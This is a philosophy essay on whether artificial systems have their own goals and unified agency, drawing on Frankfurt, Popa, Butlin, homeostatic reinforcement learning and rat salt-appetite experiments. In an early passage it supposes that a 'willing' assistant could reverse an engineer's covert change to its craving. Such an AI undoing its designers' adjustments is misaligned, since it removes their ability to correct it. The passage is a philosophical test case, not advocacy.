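Suppose a company builds an assistant for people trying to give up gambling. The assistant has something like a craving for contact, an internal signal that rises by 0.1 for every hour without a message from the user and drops to zero when one arrives. It also has a drive against disturbing him, which stays at 0.5 all night. With only these two drives, the assistant writes to a sleeping user as soon as he has been silent for more than five hours. It is a wanton, even though it may choose its words carefully.

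The company then adds a policy that the craving must not determine when the assistant writes. The simplest way to implement this is to leave the craving out of the calculation at night. The assistant then stays silent until morning without needing to represent its craving. This is no closer to Frankfurt's volition than the rule that lowered the room's target temperature when the battery was low.

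In another design, a self-model tracks both the craving and the policy. When it shows that the craving is about to override the policy, the assistant halves the craving's strength. After seven hours of silence, this lowers the craving from 0.7 to 0.35, and the assistant doesn't write. After eleven hours, it lowers the craving from 1.1 to 0.55, which is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the assistant writes and the self-model records that the craving has overridden the policy. The assistant now has the structure of the unwilling addict. If its policy favoured the craving instead, it would be closer to the willing addict.

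An engineer could test which structure an assistant has, without relying on its self-reports, by secretly making its craving grow half as fast. The wanton would do nothing about the change, and the unwilling version would have no reason to reverse it. A willing version that could adjust its own drives would turn the craving back up.

Watson's objection still applies to the unwilling version. Someone could say that the craving is what the assistant really wants and that the policy only restrains it. The self-model doesn't settle this, because it represents both. Bratman has the best reply if the policy also shapes the rest of what the assistant does, for example by making it put off a message until nine, plan a check-in for the following week and reject a reminder set for three in the morning. The policy would then connect the assistant's conduct over time in a way that the craving does not.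 To be wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense, the assistant would also need to be able to review the policy and have no tendency to change it.

Watson would require the assistant to judge that waking the user is bad for him and to be able to defend that judgement. Korsgaard would require it to accept the policy as a principle of its own. The fact that the company wrote the policy doesn't show that the assistant accepts it in this way. Nor does it rule this out, unless goals given by a designer can never be a system's own.

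To pass Velleman's test, the assistant also needs a motive to act for reasons. Suppose the user has said that he is most likely to gamble at four in the morning and has asked the assistant to check on him then. At four he has been silent for seven hours. With only the two drives, the policy and the model, the assistant halves its craving to 0.35 and stays silent, because nothing in its design lets it treat the request as a reason. With the added motive, it could write to him because he had asked. A message sent from craving would look the same, but the engineer could tell the difference by rerunning the night without the request. If the assistant had been acting on the request, it would now stay silent, though its craving would be just as strong.

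## Whether goals given by design can be a system's own

The company that built the recovery assistant wrote its policy, chose how fast its craving grows, and could change both. Many people conclude from this that the goals are the company's and not the assistant's. The philosopher Elena Popa defends a similar view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, using the example of software that monitors a user's mental health.

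The software learns which of the user's remarks are warning signs and recommends a helpline, although no programmer listed those remarks beforehand. Popa accepts that such a system can have minimal agency, but in her view its goal of getting people to seek help belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it. Any goal the software sets for itself, such as finding out how the user has been sleeping, is only a sub-goal of theirs. She makes a similar point about artificial organisms that reproduce, since scientists might choose reproduction as a cheaper way to make the next generation. Animals' goals of survival and reproduction, by contrast, come from evolution, and adult humans pursue goals of their own.

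Popa's main concern is responsibility. If the software misses a relapse, she wants us to ask what its makers were trying to achieve and whether the design suited that goal. This advice is sensible whoever owns the software's goals. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite even though the desire to bite was the dog's own. To show that a machine's goals are not its own, Popa also needs the premise that a goal belongs to whoever put it there.

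### The parity argument

People, like designed systems, don't choose their first goals. They get hunger and fear from evolution, and they learn from their upbringing what to admire and what to be ashamed of. If an outside origin made a goal someone else's, humans would have hardly any goals of their own, so having a designer can't be enough to make a machine's goals merely derived.

Chandra Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* compares designed and biological reinforcement learners. The reward function determines what counts as success, so a designer or biology has to supply it before learning starts. A program rewarded for cheese but not grapes can learn better routes to cheese. It might end up with grapes by mistake, but it can't learn to prefer them. A second reward function for choosing between such goals would also have to come from somewhere. Sripada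 thinks humans may well work the same way. For example, someone may come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he innately likes athletic displays and the company of his father and friends.

Sripada concludes that if humans are reinforcement learners, then neither humans nor machines that learn this way are truly morally responsible for what they do. Anyone who cannot believe this about humans must either deny that a fixed starting point rules out responsibility or find a relevant difference between people and machines.

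### Intention, control and benefit

Unlike evolution, an engineer intends her robot to have certain goals. Philosophers of free will use stories about manipulation to test whether this difference matters. De Marco and Cyr survey these stories in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In one by Alfred Mele, the goddess Diana creates a zygote that will grow into a man named Ernie. Because she knows the state of the world and the laws of nature, she knows that in thirty years he will do something that brings about an event she wants. Many people judge that Ernie isn't responsible for that action.

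But suppose an ordinary zygote had led to exactly the same life. The two men would have the same thoughts and feelings about their daughters, and it would be strange to say that only one of them really wanted his daughter to be happy. Ernie does serve Diana's goal, but he may never have heard of it and he doesn't act for its sake, so her having that goal doesn't stop him from having his own.

Continuing control is a better reason to treat people and machines differently, because evolution can't change what a person wants from one day to the next. In a case by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum considers whether to kill someone called White. This makes his reasoning egoistic enough that he decides to kill White, which he otherwise wouldn't have done. If the neuroscientists had wanted White to live, they wouldn't have pressed the button, so explaining what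 Plum does requires mentioning their wishes as well as his. The same is true of a robot whose operator resets its targets every hour. But having the power to reset the targets matters less than using it, because an unused power does nothing to explain what the robot did.

Who benefits from implanted values does not seem to affect whether those values are the recipient's own. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* discusses a case about Beth, a philosopher who does only as much work as she must. Her dean wants more from her, so he has a team implant the values of her industrious colleague Ann. The dean is arguably exploiting Beth, since he gains from her new devotion to work, but that devotion would be no more her own if he had acted purely for her sake.

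Breeders deliberately gave the sheepdog its urge to herd, and a shepherd directs it by whistle for his own benefit. The dog still wants to herd, and may round up ducks or children when the shepherd isn't there. Popa could reply that a dog, unlike software, also has needs that no breeder gave it. Her objection would then rest on self-maintenance rather than on who supplied the goal.

### Functions from selection and from learning

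Some philosophers agree that a goal depends on its history but deny that the history has to include a designer. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. On Ruth Millikan's theory, only pumping is its function, because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, which is why the animal has a heart. The theory also explains how a heart can malfunction, since a heart too weak to pump still has that function. But as Patrick Butlin points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), a heart can succeed or fail in this way without being an agent.

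Fred Dretske thought that agency requires learning. Suppose a bird pecks at things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and because of that correlation, learning connects the state to pecking. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske counts the pecking as an action governed by thought. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and switches on a heater, but an engineer made that connection. Evolution made the similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in high summer.

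This suggests an answer to the designer objection. Someone may have put the pellets there, but the bird pecks at them because of what has happened to it. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution or design can establish the same connection. Butlin admits that the learning requirement needs more defence, but suggests that it captures an agent's independence from what its designers knew.

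### Learning answers and learning consequences

Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but thinks his conditions for agency are too weak, because AlexNet would meet them. AlexNet was a 2012 image classifier that sorted pictures into a thousand categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program compares each answer with the correct one.

A tiny classifier can show how this works. When it detects dark eye patches in a picture, it gives the probability of a panda as

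P(panda) = 1 / (1 + e^−w)

The weight *w* starts at zero, so the probability is 0.5. The picture's label is "panda", so the correct value is 1. The training program adds the error of 0.5 to *w*, and the probability rises to 0.62. For the next panda picture, the error is 0.38, and the same update raises the probability to 0.71. The classifier has learned to answer "panda" in response to a state that correlates with pandas, just as the bird learned to peck. But its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and the feedback concerns only the picture it has just seen.

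Now take a simulated mouse that learns by reinforcement. In the first room, it can eat a crumb worth 2 points, which ends the round, or open a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is cheese worth 10. The mouse keeps an estimate *Q* of the value of each action in each situation, and after every action it calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

*R* is the reward the mouse has just received, *Q*(next) is its estimate for the best action now available, and γ, set here to 0.9, discounts later rewards. All estimates start at zero, and the mouse adds half of each error to the estimate for the action it has just taken.

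In the first round, the mouse happens to open the door. The error is zero, because it has earned nothing and expects nothing. It then eats the cheese, which gives an error of 10 and raises its estimate for eating the cheese to 5. In the second round, opening the door gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25, already more than the crumb can ever be worth. The mouse now prefers to open the door, which earns nothing itself, because doing so leads to the cheese.

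Butlin holds that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs, and that learning was sensitive to how the outputs changed its later situation. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A planner that gets a complete map from its programmer isn't one either, because it hasn't learned. But an agent remains one if engineers switch off its learning after training, because its past learning still explains what it does.

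The hardest case for Butlin is a mimic. Suppose an engineer records the trained mouse's choices and uses supervised learning to make a classifier that copies them. Both systems open the door, but Butlin counts only the mouse as an agent. If the cheese had been somewhere else during training, the mouse would have learned to go there, whereas the mimic would have learned whatever was in the records. This difference is real, and Kenton and colleagues use a similar test. But it is a difference in how the systems were trained, and someone predicting what the finished systems will do can ignore it.

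*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead bases agency on a system's present ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. On this view, the planner with the map would probably be an agent, but the mouse might not be, since it stores the value of opening the door without predicting what lies behind it.

On Butlin's account, getting the cheese is in a clear sense the mouse's own goal, because the mouse's interactions with its environment shaped what it does to get the cheese. A defender of Popa could reply that the programmer still decided that cheese was worth 10 points. Both points are right, and whether the programmer's decision makes the goal derived again depends on the premise that a goal belongs to whoever put it there.

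### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, because he has had no past dealings with the things he seems to think about. Butlin similarly holds that Swampman wouldn't be an agent straight away.

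This is hard to believe. If the front door sticks, Swampman pushes harder and then tries the back door. He would choose differently if his actions had different effects, so he passes Kenton's test. Butlin can say that Swampman becomes an agent as he starts to learn from such experiences, but Swampman's first push already looks like an attempt to get in.

Even so, ignoring history altogether removes one way to determine what a system's goals are about. A mouse's past can help to settle whether a state in its brain represents cheese or only a certain smell. Someone who credits Swampman with goals because of his present organisation has to explain in some other way what those goals are about.

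Copying raises a similar problem. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a living person's psychology. Each lives for at most a minute after that. A minuteling's apparent beliefs and desires have a causal history, unlike Swampman's, but the history is someone else's. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling would be morally responsible for a decision it made in that minute. A factory that copies a trained controller onto a thousand new robots raises the same question. Butlin requires that the system itself has gone through the learning, so whether a new robot is an agent depends on whether it counts as the same system as the one that learned.

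### Values implanted overnight

If only present structure matters, how a person got her values should make no difference. Mele tests this with a story about Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, and Chuck, who enjoys killing and trained himself to enjoy it without reservation. While Sally sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's, but leave her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

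Sally endorses her desire as fully as Chuck endorses his. Harry Frankfurt accepted that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Many people still judge Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers. Replacing the psychologists with a freak electromagnetic storm doesn't seem to change the verdict, so it can't depend on anybody's intentions.

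Mele concludes that some histories take away responsibility, but he doesn't think an agent needs a history to be responsible. He imagines a woman called Athena who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. He isn't sure she is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for her first action. Sally's problem is that others suddenly replaced values she was responsible for having, without her consent, and left her with nothing of her old character to resist the new desire.

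The verdict about Sally also doesn't show that her goal isn't her own. She plans the killing, adjusts the plan to avoid getting caught, and would regard George's escape as a failure. De Marco and Cyr report Michael McKenna's view that people like Sally are as responsible for their actions as anyone else, but are responsible for fewer things because they aren't responsible for the characters from which they act. On this view, we can say that the goal is Sally's even though the character behind it is not her doing. But we must also accept that she is to blame for killing George, which many people will find too harsh.

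A newly built robot is more like Ernie than Sally, because it has no earlier values to erase. A common explanation of Sally's case is that the psychologists bypassed her capacity to assess her own values, but Diana finished her work before Ernie had any such capacity. De Marco and Cyr point out that this explanation can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences may well change our attitudes by bypassing this capacity, so bypassing alone can't disqualify a value. Sally's case therefore gives the designer objection little support when a machine is new. It would matter more if a robot had revised and defended its goals for years before its maker replaced them overnight.

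### A simulated microbe with no stated objective

An engineer could try to avoid giving a system its goals by giving it only an environment. In *Artificial Id* (September 2026), the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov reported an experiment of this kind with a simulated microbe in a virtual Petri dish. The dish has two local sources, one of which is food. The microbe senses the direction and strength of each, and a long-range signal gives it a rough estimate of where the food is. A weak built-in command pushes it toward that estimate. A controller adds its own push, and in the worlds where sensing matters, the controller consists of twenty adjustable numbers.

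Each controller has a clock that runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller replaces it in the same body, which keeps its position and speed. The controller never senses its clock and receives no reward or score, but controllers that stay near food last longer and so leave more descendants.

Shkolnikov ran each condition three times, with 2,048 lineages over 100 controller lifetimes. He measured occupancy, the share of time spent near food, over the last twenty lifetimes.

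In the first world, the rough estimate was fairly accurate. The controllers evolved a nearly constant backward push, although he had expected them to learn to steer using sensory input. The push kept the body too slow to turn and, together with the built-in command, held it just inside the feeding area. A constant push that used no sensory input did equally well. A hand-built controller that steered using sensory input did better, but selection never produced one like it.

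In the second world, the estimate was out of date, and the controllers evolved to steer by the local food signal. The third world began with such controllers. Halfway through, Shkolnikov either swapped left and right in the food signal or moved the food to the other source.

| Condition | Occupancy in the three runs |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date estimate, evolved controllers | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 |
| Signal swapped, evolution continues | Above 0.405 in every run |
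| Signal swapped, evolution stopped | Below 0.01 |
| Food moved, evolution continues | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 |
| Food moved, evolution stopped | 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 |

For comparison, in the second world the initial controllers had an occupancy of 0.034, the best constant push reached 0.405, and the hand-built controller reached 0.674. When food had no effect on lifespan, controllers stayed below 0.405, and evolved controllers did much worse without the food signal. These results are good evidence that selection produced the steering. The effect sizes are less certain because lineages in the same run share a world and a random stream, so each condition has only three independent results. The outcome also depends on how mutation works. After the signal swap, one version with a fixed mutation size stayed near zero in all three runs, while another reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

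Useful steering therefore arose without anyone giving the controller a task objective. Shkolnikov calls this a drive, meaning any influence that determines whether behaviour continues, stops or changes. The experiment doesn't show a drive in the narrower sense of a signal tied to a set point. He acknowledges that survival acts as a fitness criterion for the population. He chose that criterion when he made the clock run slowly near food, which put the objective in the world instead of in the controller.

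On Millikan's theory, the function of the evolved connection between the food signal and the steering is to keep the microbe near food. Whether the microbe has a goal on Butlin's account is less clear, because no individual controller learns anything. Shkolnikov attributes agency to the lasting combination of population and body, not to any one controller. Popa could call the backward push a sub-goal that served Shkolnikov's criterion in a way he hadn't foreseen. But natural selection produced animals' steering in much the same way, so if the microbe's goal isn't its own, that must be because a person chose the criterion, and Ernie's case suggests that this isn't a good enough reason.

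### A system that changes its own goals

Bach's set-point generator was one attempt to describe a system that produces goals for itself. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) offer a more formal one in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. Their system has a lower level that adjusts continuous quantities, such as neural activity, and an upper level that chooses equations for the lower level to satisfy.

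Suppose *X* multiplies a number by *k* and *Y* adds *b* to it. The upper level might set an equation requiring that the order of the operations make no difference. The results of the two orders differ by (*k* − 1)*b*, which is the error. If *k* is 2 and *b* is 3, the error is 3, and the lower level can remove it by reducing *b* to zero. The upper level then follows a law of its own to replace the equation with another, which gives the lower level a new goal. Ohmura and colleagues identify this law with the "I" that initiates action.

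They concede that it is "not yet fully clear" how a system determines meaningful goals internally. The model shows how a system could keep changing its goals without outside instructions, but not why the system should care whether the order of two operations matters. The upper law also needs a source, and if an engineer wrote it, Popa can raise the same objection to that law.

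## Whether reconciling conflicting drives produces a single agent

Asking whether a goal is a system's own assumes that there is a single system to own it. A hungry, thirsty and cold animal may have drives that favour three different directions, but it can walk in only one at a time. Steady behaviour doesn't show that anything has reconciled these drives, since the two control loops described earlier held a variable steady at a value that was neither loop's goal. The sufficiency claim relies on the goal hierarchy to reconcile the drives, but some ways of ranking them don't give the animal a consistent goal.

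### Majority rule among three drives

Suppose the animal can go to a bush with berries and some shelter (*x*), a windy pond with a few snails (*y*), or a sunny rock with a puddle on it (*z*). Each drive has its own ranking of the three places, based on how well they would satisfy it.

| Drive | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | *x* (berries) | *y* (snails) | *z* (nothing to eat) |
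| Thirst | *y* (plenty of water) | *z* (a puddle) | *x* (nothing to drink) |
| Cold | *z* (sun) | *x* (shelter) | *y* (wind) |

One simple rule is to compare two places at a time and prefer the one that more drives favour. The bush beats the pond because hunger and cold both favour it. The pond beats the rock on hunger and thirst. But the rock beats the bush on thirst and cold, so the preferences run in a circle and no place beats both of the others. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form such a circle.

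The animal's choice then depends on the order of the comparisons. If it compares the bush with the pond and then the winner with the rock, it goes to the rock. If it starts with the pond and the rock, it ends up at the bush. It might also walk in circles until it collapsed, because it prefers the rock to the bush, the pond to the rock, and the bush to the pond. Two of its three drives would favour every step. The animal as a whole therefore has no consistent goal, even though each of its drives is consistent.

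The animal could avoid the circle by always obeying hunger first, but then it might die of thirst to get a little more food. A better method is to score how much each place matters for each drive, then add the scores. Suppose that for hunger the bush scores 6, the pond 2 and the rock 0. For thirst, the pond scores 4, the rock 2 and the bush 0, and for cold, the rock scores 3, the bush 1 and the pond 0. The totals are 7 for the bush, 6 for the pond and 5 for the rock. Ranking places by their totals can't produce a circle, because if one total is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first is also higher than the third. But adding the scores assumes that a point of hunger counts as much as a point of thirst, and something has to set that ratio.

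### Drive as distance, reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set the rate with a single measure of how far the body is from all its set points. Each regulated variable *h*, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point *h\**. The drive *D* combines all the deviations:

D = (Σ |h\* − h|^n)^(1/m)

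The constants *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises as deviations grow. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

In the simplest useful case, *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, so the drive is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose an animal is short of 4 units of energy and 1 unit of water. Its drive is 16 + 1 = 17. A unit of food lowers this to 9 + 1 = 10, a reward of 7, while a unit of water lowers it to 16, a reward of 1, so the animal should eat. The next two units of food bring rewards of 5 and 3. The animal is then short of 1 unit of each, and food and water are equally rewarding.

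The same sum can handle an outcome that helps one need and harms another. A handful of salty nuts might supply 2 units of energy and use up 1 unit of water. For the animal at the start, this lowers the drive from 17 to 4 + 4 = 8, a reward of 9. A second handful would raise the drive from 8 to 9, so the animal does better to stop after the first and drink.

In this version, the reward for food is 7 however thirsty the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin want other needs to reduce that reward, because hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. This happens when *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 2, the reward for the first unit of food is about 7.0 if the animal is short of 1 unit of water but only about 4.3 if it is short of 4. The value of satisfying one drive then depends on the state of the others.

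Their main result connects reward with physiological stability. Animals discount later rewards, and the same discount γ can be applied to later drives. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start, then for any path that ends at the set point:

discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted drives

When the discount factor γ is below 1, behaviour that maximises reward also minimises deviation from the set points. For example, an animal short of 2 units of energy might have a drive of 4 and a γ of 0.9, with each reward equal to the fall in its drive. If it eats a unit at a time, its drive falls to 1 and then to 0, and its rewards of 3 and 1 are worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. If it first lets its deficit grow to 3, its drive goes to 9, 4, 1 and 0, and its rewards of −5, 5, 3 and 1 are worth 2.66. Without discounting, both paths would earn 4, and the animal would have no reason to avoid starving itself before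 a meal.

The model assumes discounting and a path that ends at the set point. It also assumes that the set points are fixed, that the animal can observe its internal state fully, and that it estimates the effects of food and drink without bias. The last assumption often fails. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate its effect on their internal state. They model very tasty food by adding a bonus to its reward. With a bonus of 2, an animal already at its set point gets a reward of −1 + 2 = 1 for another unit of food, so it overeats by one unit before it stops.

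The proof is sound, but it follows almost directly from defining reward as a fall in drive. It also holds for any drive function that is zero at the set point, including one that weights water a hundred times as heavily as food. It therefore shows that an animal with a single measure of need can pursue reward and stability together, but not that animals have such a measure or how it should weight different needs. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they cannot yet explain rewards such as company and novelty, which don't correspond to any regulated variable.

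### What happens when a need changes

Two older experiments support parts of the theory. In the first, experimenters gave rats a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to counteract a deviation before it happened, as the theory predicts.

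In the second experiment, thirsty animals readily pecked a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Both methods satisfied thirst. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals use the taste and feel of what they swallow to estimate how much it will reduce a drive, before the reduction occurs.

A stronger test is whether a drive can change the value of a goal without new learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats with three metal levers. One lever came out of the wall shortly before a solution three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. Another came out before sugar water, and the third was paired with neither solution. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the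 salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever came out again, with no salt. The rats approached it on its first appearance and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

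None of these rats had ever enjoyed the solution, so they could not have learned to want the lever from past pleasure. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's value when the animal meets it, combining a memory of the taste with the body's present state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier studies in which rats short of sodium sought out a sour or bitter flavour they had once tasted together with salt. The new experiment shows that this kind of change can reverse strong disgust.

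Treating drive as the squared deviation from a set point explains the reversal. If sodium is at its set point, 3 units of salt raise the drive from 0 to 9, a reward of −9. If the rat is short of 4 units, the same salt lowers the drive from 16 to 1, a reward of 15. Some earlier models instead multiplied a stored value by the degree of need, but a positive multiplier can't make a negative value positive. A rat that had only stored the value −9 would still have stayed away, so the result supports the theory only for animals that predict the outcome and evaluate it by their current need. The result is also hard to explain in MicroPsi, where a situation becomes a goal when pleasure follows it.

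The experiment is good evidence that drives can revalue goals immediately. It is weaker evidence that they do so through one shared measure, since Robinson and Berridge changed only one need and didn't make the rats choose between salt and sugar. They also point out that rats in other experiments did not work for salt until they had tasted it again in the new state. If both findings hold for the same animal, it might run to a cue for salt while not working for it, because two systems in its brain value salt differently at the same moment.

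Some evidence also suggests that different drives depend on different chemistry. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in rats respond to salt according to how much sodium the rat needs. However, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in motivation, changed the rats' water intake but not their appetite for salt. The brain could still compare the two drives on a common scale, but probably not through dopamine in that region.

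### One currency for human choices

People have to weigh food and water against money, safety, friendship and much else. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that people make many kinds of decision by placing the options on a single scale of value. The scale has to show how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. The three drives only ranked the bush, the pond and the rock, so they lacked this information.

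Sripada cites brain-imaging studies in which activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and social rewards alike. This activity also predicts how people will trade such goods for one another. He adds that it is hard to see how people could make these trades without a common scale. With ten kinds of good, they would need a separate exchange rate for each of 45 pairs and would have to revise many of the rates whenever one good changed.

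Sripada's critics include the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who point to policy gradients, learning methods that adjust the probability of each action directly. A system might learn to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, but those probabilities don't measure what any move is worth. Sripada replies that the system still uses the total reward from each round to decide how far to adjust the probabilities. Value affects learning but may play no part at the time of choice. If he is right, a system can reconcile its drives while learning and then act without weighing anything.

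The critics also ask what happens when two systems in the same brain disagree. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system recommends B without giving a value to compare with the 12. Sripada suggests that the brain compares the systems themselves, according to how accurate, fast and effortful each has been, and follows the better one. He cites evidence that people plan more when accuracy earns them more, but only in tasks where planning improves accuracy. A simple rule of planning whenever the stakes are high would not produce this pattern.

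Competition between planning and habit explains how one action is selected, but not how a person's choices become consistent. Someone who follows the plan when rested and the habit when tired may choose A over B every morning and B over A every evening.

Context effects raise a similar problem. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. When a third candidate very similar to A applies, A's share falls to about a quarter and B keeps half. An employer with fixed values for A and B should not change her mind about them because somebody else has applied. In the explanation Sripada favours, attention moves between personality and hard work while evidence for each candidate accumulates. Attention to personality favours both A and the newcomer, so they split the resulting choices, while attention to hard work favours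 only B.

This explains the effect well, but it weakens the connection between a common currency and a unified agent. The currency lets people compare dissimilar things at a given moment, but it doesn't guarantee that they will weigh them the same way next time. Sripada also concedes that people who use shortcuts, such as rejecting every flat without a balcony, don't choose directly by overall value. Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, propose that the brain compares how likely each course of action is to turn out best. The shared scale may therefore be probability rather than value, though estimating that probability still involves comparing the values of outcomes.

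### Unity of purpose as a dimension of agency

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked consistency among a system's goals. He summarised his argument in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026). Followers of Dennett hold that a system has goals only if those goals make sense of its behaviour as a whole, which requires some coherence. Realists look for goals among a system's internal representations and can identify each one separately, so their approach allows a system to have fifty goals that constantly frustrate one another.

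Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants his friends' respect. If he takes a third pastry because he is hungry, then puts it in the bin because people are looking, he loses the pastry and his friends have still seen him take it. Each action serves one of his goals at the time, and he might calculate both perfectly, but he lacks a stable trade-off between the two goals.

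Shea concludes that a system becomes more of an agent as its mechanisms for consistency and unity of purpose become more sophisticated. A system needs these mechanisms more as it gets better at pursuing goals, because it then has more ways to undo its own work. He thinks engineers who want to build agents will have to design or train these mechanisms into them. Including the mechanisms would add a sixth dimension to Dung's profile of agency.

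A thermostat never undermines itself, but it gets no credit on this dimension because it has only one goal and no mechanism for reconciling several. MicroPsi does have a simple mechanism of this kind, a selection threshold that discourages switching between motives. Human inconsistency is not a counterexample, because Shea regards a good deal of it as normal and asks only for some unity. In a doctoral dissertation, Mosdell (2012) goes further and argues against the common assumption that rational agents must be unified. If he is right, a person who trades work against family differently in different parts of her life may be no less a rational agent.

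It is less clear that unity of purpose makes a system one agent instead of several that cooperate well. Suppose two robots share a charger. One needs 4 units of charge and the other needs 1, and a scheduler minimises the sum of their squared deficits. Giving a unit of charge to the first robot reduces this sum by 7, while giving it to the second reduces it by 1. These are the same numbers as for the hungry animal, but the robots seem to be two agents sharing a charger fairly, not one agent.

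Each robot can carry on without the other, whereas hunger can't operate apart from the animal. On the self-maintenance view, the animal's needs also belong to one individual because its parts sustain one another, which the robots' parts need not do. Someone who follows Dennett could reply that the scheduler and both robots are one agent for predicting which robot gets charged and two for predicting which robot delivers which parcel. On either view, counting the drives doesn't settle how many agents there are.

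### Whether anyone decides

One might object that a fixed exchange rate settles conflicts without anyone deciding them. Suppose the designer of the hungry animal had weighted water nine times as heavily. The drive at the start would be 16 + 9 = 25. The reward for food would still be 7, but the reward for water would now be 9, so the animal would drink first. Its body and surroundings would be the same, so the change in its behaviour would come entirely from a number the designer chose.

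A defender can reply that the rate doesn't make the choice by itself. With the same rate, the animal eats first if it isn't thirsty or knows that the pond is dry. The defender can also question what "anyone" means here. If deciding required a further decider inside the animal to read the totals, that decider would need preferences of its own, and the same problem would arise for it. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, see promise in designs where control emerges from activity spread across the system, without a "central executive" whose powers remain mysterious. A person likewise decides to have lunch even though no part of their brain does. This answer seems sufficient for minimal agency, and probably for intentional agency.

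Reconciling conflicting drives is not sufficient for reflective agency. Suppose a nurse accepts every extra shift she is offered, then works out that she has been giving up evenings with her son for 15 pounds an hour, and is appalled. Her choices had been consistent, so a common scale of value had already resolved the conflict between money and family. But she would say that she had never decided on that rate, and she rejects it now that she sees it. Frankfurt would say that she had never endorsed the desire she was acting on.

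Whether a reinforcement learner could do the same depends on which rate it revises. In his talk on moral responsibility, Sripada argues that an initial exchange rate does not matter less and less with experience the way an initial belief does, because beliefs have to meet a standard of accuracy, whereas the reward function is itself the standard. He could still explain the nurse's change of mind by saying that she had misjudged what the evenings were worth by a standard she already had.

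The hungry animal could also correct a mistake of that kind, such as overestimating how much energy the berries contain. But it couldn't be appalled by its exchange rate, because the rate is built into its drive function and nothing in the animal represents it. It would need a model of its own choices to discover the rate as the nurse did.

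## Whether a self-model does any work in control

The hungry animal would need a model of its choices to discover its own exchange rate between food and water, but the model would affect its behaviour only if something in the animal used it. The sufficiency claim requires a self-model that the system uses in control, and it isn't obvious how often that happens. Bach holds that the self isn't the controller, and a person's picture of herself might only describe decisions that other processes make. There is also an opposing argument, based on a theorem from 1970, that nothing can control well without a model.

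### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that controls an outcome by responding to events in a system. They measured its success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome never varies and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable.

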